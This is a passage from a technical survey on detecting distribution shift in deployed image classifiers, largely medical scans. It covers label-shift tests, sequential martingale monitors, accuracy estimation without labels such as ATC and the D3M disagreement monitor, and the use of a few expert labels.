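Confidence and feature distance can both miss a label shift. If healthy and diseased scans get similar confidence scores and lie about equally far from their class averages, a change in the proportion of diseased scans leaves the distributions of both scores almost unchanged. Testing a larger window of images doesn't help in that case, but the proportion of scans predicted as diseased still changes.

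Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The share of scans it labels as diseased is

$$q = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)$$

where π is the true share of diseased patients. If π doubles from 10% to 20%, q rises from 18% to 26%. In a window of 200 scans, the model labels about 52 as diseased instead of 36, an excess of about three standard deviations.

The operator can also solve the equation for π. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does this for any number of classes, using the confusion matrix, which records how often the model assigns each label to images of each true class. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. It would not be invertible if the model flagged healthy and diseased scans equally often, because q would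 then not depend on π.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that classify text by changing the frequencies of topics in a stream of news articles, with imbalances of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. Monitors that used confidence or the distance between feature vectors detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels in windows of 50 detected it in 95% of streams with one model and 99% with another, after about 36 articles on average. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the target of 5%. A change milder than these large imbalances would take longer to detect. If one of ten equally common classes loses a tenth of its images, its share falls only from 10% to 9.1%, a drop smaller than the chance variation in a window of 200 images.

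The contrast was less extreme with medical images. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, MMD on feature vectors detected fewer than half of the changes in disease frequency on average. With 1,000 images, combining MMD on features with KS tests on class probabilities detected over 80% of shifts of nearly every kind, whether the change was in the disease, the patients or the scanner.

The monitor can also tell these causes apart. After an alarm, it estimates the new class frequencies from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match them. If the feature vectors no longer differ significantly, it attributes the shift to the class frequencies. If they still differ, the images themselves must have changed. This method correctly identified 85% of pure changes in disease frequency with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When disease frequency and image characteristics changed together, it identified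 85% of cases with 1,000 images.

### Repeated tests and running bets

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test, but a monitor may run one every day. The 9,266 cases in the London deployment would fill 46 windows of 200 cases. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁶, or about 91%. Testing each window at a level of about 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the operator would have to know the number of windows in advance, and each test would be less likely to detect a real shift.

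A sequential test instead accumulates evidence image by image. It works like a series of fair bets that start with a wealth of 1. For each new image, the monitor finds the percentile p of its score among the reference scores and multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The monitor sets η, the size and direction of the bet, before it processes the image. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the wealth stays the same on average and is called a martingale. If a shift pushes the scores upward, a positive η makes the wealth grow. With η = 1, each image at the 90th percentile multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and nine in a row raise it from 1 to 20.7.

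The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If there is no shift, the probability of an alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs, according to a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The score can be a confidence signal or a feature distance. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, uses the distance from an image's feature vector to its nearest neighbour in the stream.

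The standard version ranks each image among the earlier images in the same stream, so it can detect only a change within the stream. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated changes in class frequencies that lowered accuracy. When the change was present from the first observation, the wealth did not grow, and when it began early in deployment, only a small fraction of runs detected it. Shifted images also join the comparison set, which makes later shifted images look ordinary.

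A fixed reference set avoids this problem but creates another. If the reference set happens to contain too few high scores, ordinary images will keep getting high percentiles, and the wealth will grow without any shift. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, correct for this exactly. The scores of n reference images divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the probability that image t falls into interval j is

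$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where N_j is the number of earlier images from the stream that fell there. With 20 reference images, the first new image has a 1 in 21 chance of landing in the top interval. If it does, the chance for the second image rises to 2 in 22, because the interval may simply be wide. The monitor bets against these probabilities instead of assuming that all intervals are equally likely.

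The method was tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the entropy of a ResNet-20's class probabilities as the only score. The test covered 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, and every stream was corrupted from its first image. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
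|---|---|---|---|
| Rank martingale | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Rank martingale with two kinds of bet | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional conformal martingale | over 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The conditional conformal martingale also uses a fixed reference set, but applies a penalty to every bet to account for errors in that set. With few reference images, the penalty is so large that it cancels most of the evidence.

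The basic rank martingale bets only on whether scores will move up or down. If a shift makes the model more confident about some images and less confident about others, the effects can cancel. The second kind of bet, on whether scores move towards the extremes or the middle, covers this case. In simulations of such symmetric changes, the basic version detected almost none of them within 1,000 observations, while the combined version detected nearly all of them.

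A small reference set also limits what can be detected by any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores. If scores follow a bell curve and shift by half a standard deviation, Kuang and Xia's bound implies that no such test with 20 reference images and α = 5% can detect the shift more than about 72% of the time, even on an endless stream. With 50 reference images, the limit is about 97%.

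Real shifts often come after months of normal operation, which makes them harder for many sequential tests to detect. Bets on ordinary images tend to lose wealth, especially when there is a penalty, and the monitor has to win it back after the shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect with the entropy of a ViT-B/16 and 1,000 reference images. After 8,000 clean ImageNet images, the conditional conformal martingale took a median of 245 corrupted images to raise an alarm, while their own method took 51. Their method divides the initial wealth among many strategies that start betting at different times, so a strategy that starts just after the shift has lost nothing on the earlier images.

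Later strategies get smaller shares of the initial wealth, so the delay still grows with the logarithm of the clean period's length. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that some such growth is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit. Classical methods instead set a minimum average time between false alarms, and their worst-case delay doesn't depend on how long the clean period was. A hospital that can easily investigate one false alarm a year may prefer a classical method.

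### Video frames and seasons

All these guarantees assume that, without a shift, the order of the images carries no information. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption because they show nearly the same scene. Suppose a window of 200 frames covers ten scenes with 20 almost identical frames each, and a threshold flags 5% of ordinary scenes. One flagged scene produces 20 flagged frames, which is more than three standard deviations above the expected 10 if the test treats the frames as independent. About 40% of ordinary windows contain at least one flagged scene, so the test raises a false alarm that often instead of 5% of the time.

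Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem. One partial remedy is to keep a single frame per scene, though the window then takes longer to fill. Another is to keep related images together when computing the p-value. Roschewitz and colleagues had four images per mammography exam and shuffled whole exams in the MMD test, because shuffling related images separately can cause more false alarms. Correlated frames also affect sequential tests, since a run of similar frames with high scores makes the wealth grow even on an ordinary road.

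Seasonal change is a real but usually expected distribution shift. A drone's monitor that uses a reference set from summer is likely to raise an alarm every winter. A reference set that covers the whole year doesn't solve this, because a window of January images is not a random sample of the year. If a quarter of the reference images show snow and 90% of the January images do, a window test will correctly report a difference. The operator could compare January with the previous January, but this requires a year of data and leaves about a twelfth of the images in each reference set. Comparing each week with the week before needs less data, but a lens that clouds over gradually might never change enough in one week to raise an alarm.

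## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A window-level test can show that a hospital's images have changed, but accuracy can also fall when the images stay the same. Suppose a network sorts mammograms by breast density with 90% accuracy. A new guideline then moves the border between two categories, which changes the correct category for 8% of the scans, all of which the network had classified correctly. Accuracy falls to 82%, although the scans have not changed.

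No label-free signal can reveal a pure concept shift, because the distribution of images stays the same, and so does the distribution of every score computed from them.

Even when the images change, they aren't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that labelled training data and unlabelled new images determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if some assumption about the shift determines the new P(y|x), the probability of each label given an image.

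The same unlabeled scans can be compatible with either a fall or a rise in accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier labels a scan as diseased whenever it shows a certain pattern. In the training data, half the patients are diseased, and the pattern appears in 80% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 85% of the time. In use, the share of scans with the pattern drops from 45% to 17%. Under covariate shift, a scan with the pattern still has an 89% chance of disease and one without it still has an 82% chance of being healthy, so accuracy falls to 83%. Under label shift, the pattern is as common within each group as before, so 10% of the new patients must be diseased, and accuracy rises to 89%.

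*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating accuracy assume that P(y|x) stays the same. Unlabelled data cannot generally test this assumption. According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), estimating whether one classifier could fit both the old and the new labels generally requires new labels.

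### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Importance weighting applies the covariate-shift assumption directly. Developers weight each labelled image by how much more or less common such images have become, then recompute the accuracy. In the example, scans with the pattern get a weight of 17/45 and the others 83/55, which gives an estimated accuracy of 83%. For real images, the weights are ratios of densities, which are hard to estimate, and images unlike anything in the training data have no labelled counterparts to weight.

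Other methods use the network's outputs. Suppose a network is right on 90% of held-out scans from the old scanner, with an average confidence of 94%. On new scans, its average confidence is 88%.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average MSP on the new scans | 88% | The network is calibrated on the new scans |
| Difference of confidences | 90% − (94% − 88%) | 84% | Accuracy falls by as much as average confidence |
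| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Share of new scans above a threshold | 78% | The share below the threshold still equals the share of errors |
| Agreement of two networks | Share of new scans that both label alike | 85%, if they agree that often | The networks disagree as often as one of them is wrong |

Garg and colleagues introduced ATC, in which developers choose a confidence threshold using the held-out scans. The network is wrong on 10% of these scans, so developers set the threshold at the 10th percentile of their confidence scores. If 78% of the new scans score above it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate is correct if the number of new scans below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if the network is confident in some errors and unsure of some correct answers.

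With two classes, temperature scaling changes the average confidence but not the ATC estimate, because it preserves the order of the scores. ATC can also remain accurate despite some changes in how reliably a network's shortcuts predict the label. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple classifier with two features, one that determines the label and one that only correlates with it, as a ruler in the image might correlate with a malignant lesion. ATC's estimate remains exact when the correlation weakens or reverses. But if the range of the feature that determines the label shrinks, so that the classes move closer together, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

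Kalita and Singh compared these estimates on CIFAR-10 images with six kinds of corruption added. ATC had a mean error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for average confidence. They tested only four convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet features, but Garg and colleagues found a similar advantage in a wider range of tests. The table gives their mean errors in percentage points for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, after temperature scaling.

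| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, seen subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

The last row shows how silent failure affects these estimates. An ATC error of 14.5 points is too large to distinguish a network that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 65%.

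Difference of confidences overestimates accuracy when a model's average confidence falls less than its accuracy. When Su and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes, its average confidence fell by only 11.2 points, so the method predicts an accuracy of 91.0 − 11.2 = 79.8%, but the true accuracy was 60.7%. Corruptions that reduced its accuracy by about as much lowered its confidence by 18.6 points, which would give an estimate of about 72%.

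Labelled examples of one shift don't fully correct the accuracy estimate for another. An operator who learned from the corruptions to multiply the fall in confidence by 1.6 would still predict about 73% accuracy for the unseen subtypes. Garg and colleagues tried a similar correction on Living-17, fitting it on labelled shifts of the seen subtypes. On the unseen subtypes, it reduced the error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any correction.

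Accuracy can also be the wrong quantity to estimate. If 1% of patients have cancer, a network that labels every scan as healthy is right 99% of the time. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. A single temperature can match average confidence to overall accuracy without correcting either problem. Their tool MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each class and can also estimate sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the network detects. If the adjusted probabilities add up to 18 cancers among the scans labelled as cancer and 6 among the rest, the estimated sensitivity is 18/24, or 75%. MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, but it still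 relies on each class's adjustment remaining valid after the shift.

Another approach is to compare the network's predictions with those of a model trained on broader data. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average the network's class probabilities with those of CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. They count a prediction as wrong if it agrees too little with the average. Over ten datasets, the resulting performance estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best method that used only the network's own outputs. With another model in place of CLIP, the figure was 7.3. The method assumes that the second model is often right where the first is wrong, which is doubtful for mammograms if the second model learned mostly from ordinary photographs.

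### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen, which should be easier than estimating the accuracy itself. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed for this purpose. D3M relies on the fact that many classifiers can fit the same training data. If those classifiers disagree about new images, the training data do not determine the right answers for those images.

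1. Developers train a network whose head gives a bell curve for each logit instead of a single number. The network predicts the class with the highest average probability over these curves.
2. They calibrate the monitor on batches of ordinary images, without using labels. For each image in a batch, the monitor draws logits from the curves, applies a temperature and draws a label from the resulting probabilities. It repeats this 5,000 times and keeps the largest share of labels that differ from the network's predictions. The developers store this maximum for 1,000 batches.
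3. In deployment, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new images. It raises an alarm if the result is among the top 10% of the stored values.

The last step needs no training images, which helps if a hospital cannot keep old patients' scans. However, the monitor draws the labels for each image independently, so the 5,000 sets of labels are not the answers of 5,000 consistent classifiers. The maximum depends mostly on how much probability the network gives to labels other than its prediction, so it should behave much like average confidence and miss many of the same silent failures.

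The guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version of the method, which searches all classifiers with low training error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed network. The guarantees also assume that the relationship between images and labels doesn't change. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the network more on the new images than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level.

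This limits false alarms about disagreement, but disagreement can rise without any loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues try to link rising disagreement to falling accuracy with a lemma that requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new images. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. Disagreement cannot rise by more than the distance itself, so no real shift meets the condition. The implication does hold in reverse if the labelling rule is among the classifiers considered. When the network's accuracy falls, it must disagree more with at least one accurate classifier, because it disagrees more with the rule itself.

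The experiments included two harmful shifts in images. One used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that was collected to resemble CIFAR-10 but on which many networks are slightly less accurate. The other used images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital outside the training data. The table shows the share of shifted batches that each monitor flagged at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | New hospital, 10 images | New hospital, 50 images |
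|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of an ensemble | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The two disagreement monitors did best overall, especially with small batches. Detectron fine-tunes networks to disagree on each new batch, so it needs the training data and much more computation. D3M's results are somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for a high detection rate on these same shifts, and counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on ordinary images.

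Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift using hospital records instead of images. A network trained on records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days, and it remained about as accurate in later years. They report on the project's website that D3M raised few alarms on the later records, while monitors based on distances between distributions flagged them heavily. When they trained a network on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on patients over 85, performance fell and D3M detected the change. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that D3M would ignore a harmless change of scanner.

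### A pathology model at two new hospitals

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) make such a comparison for images. They tested PathGen-CLIP, which compares a small patch of lymph-node tissue with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The reference patches came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the shifted patches came from two hospitals with other scanners, here called hospitals 4 and 5.

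For each new hospital, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches and measured how far the feature vectors had shifted. They also computed an index of the model's confidence from the probability of tumour, p:

$$\text{index} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_i \left| p_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

The index is 0 if every probability is 0.5 and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. With two classes, it equals twice the average MSP minus 1.

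| Measure | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to ordinary batches | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC for tumours | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

At hospital 4, confidence and feature distance both gave a warning, and the model had become much worse at recognising tumours. At hospital 5, the Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large as at hospital 4, but confidence rose and the model did slightly better than before. The size of the shift was therefore a poor guide to whether it was harmful.

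The confidence index moved in the right direction in both cases but would have greatly understated the damage at hospital 4. A fall of 0.05 to 0.06 in the index means average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points, so difference of confidences would have predicted an accuracy loss of about 3 points. Guan and Zhou report AUROC instead of accuracy, but a fall of about 0.25 suggests a much larger loss.

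The study has 40 batches but only two new hospitals, so it gives only two independent examples of whether confidence tracks harm. Guan and Zhou also used labels to put equal numbers of tumour and normal patches in every batch. In practice, a change in the share of tumours could move the index even if the model handled each class as well as before. The errors caused by rulers in Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin photographs also show that steady confidence does not prove a shift is harmless.

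Whether a shift does harm also depends on the model. The shift to Hospital 5 was harmless for PathGen-CLIP, but Nguyen and colleagues used tissue from the same hospital as their harmful shift because it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet trained on the first three hospitals. A hospital that replaces its model therefore cannot assume that a scanner change will be harmless for the new model because it did not reduce the old model's accuracy.

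### Using a few labels

A small random sample of labels can show that an accuracy estimate is badly wrong. If the ResNet-50 were right on 61 of 100 labelled images from the unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 51% to 71%, which would rule out the estimate of 80%.

Detecting smaller changes requires more labels, because halving the interval's width takes four times as many. In the breast density example, 100 labels would give an interval of roughly 74% to 90% around the new accuracy of 82%, so the hospital could barely rule out the old accuracy of 90%. With 400 labels, the interval would be 78% to 86%. The new guideline triggers no alarm because it doesn't change the images, so the hospital would have to label random scans on a regular schedule to notice the drop in accuracy.

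Some monitors are designed to use labels. MLDemon, which Nguyen and colleagues mention among related work, periodically requests labels from experts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* runs a sequential test on the model's errors, using labels that may arrive late. In cancer screening, the delay can be years. A second reading by a radiologist provides a label sooner, but the radiologist may miss the same tumour as the network.

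Alarms can help a hospital decide which images to label. Suppose a feature-distance monitor flags 200 of 1,000 recent scans, and a radiologist labels 50 flagged scans and 50 others, chosen at random within each group. The network is right on 30 of the flagged scans and 46 of the others. Its estimated accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 92\% \approx 86\%$$

Averaging all 100 results would give 76%, because flagged scans make up half of the labelled sample but only a fifth of the total. The margin of error for overall accuracy is about 7 points, much the same as for 100 scans chosen at random from the whole window. However, labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged scans gives a better estimate for the flagged group, with a margin of about 14 points. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 20 flagged scans, with a margin of about 21 points.

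If the network was equally accurate on the flagged and unflagged scans, the hospital could treat the shift as probably harmless and add the new scans to the monitor's reference set. Low accuracy on the flagged scans would justify sending such scans to a radiologist and labelling more of them to find the cause. The unflagged scans need labels too, because the network may fail on scans the monitor does not flag. If the disease is rare, a random sample will contain few cases. For example, if one scan in 100 shows cancer, 1,000 randomly chosen scans would include only about ten cancers. The radiologist should therefore also label extra scans on which the network predicted disease, although these would not show how many cancers the network misses.

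The new labels can also improve the monitor. Kalita and Singh combined confidence scores with image-change checks to detect errors. When they fitted this combination on labelled images with the same kind of noise as the test images, its AUROC was 0.13 higher than that of confidence scores alone. The gain was 0.067 when the labelled images had other kinds of noise, and 0.009 when they were clean.
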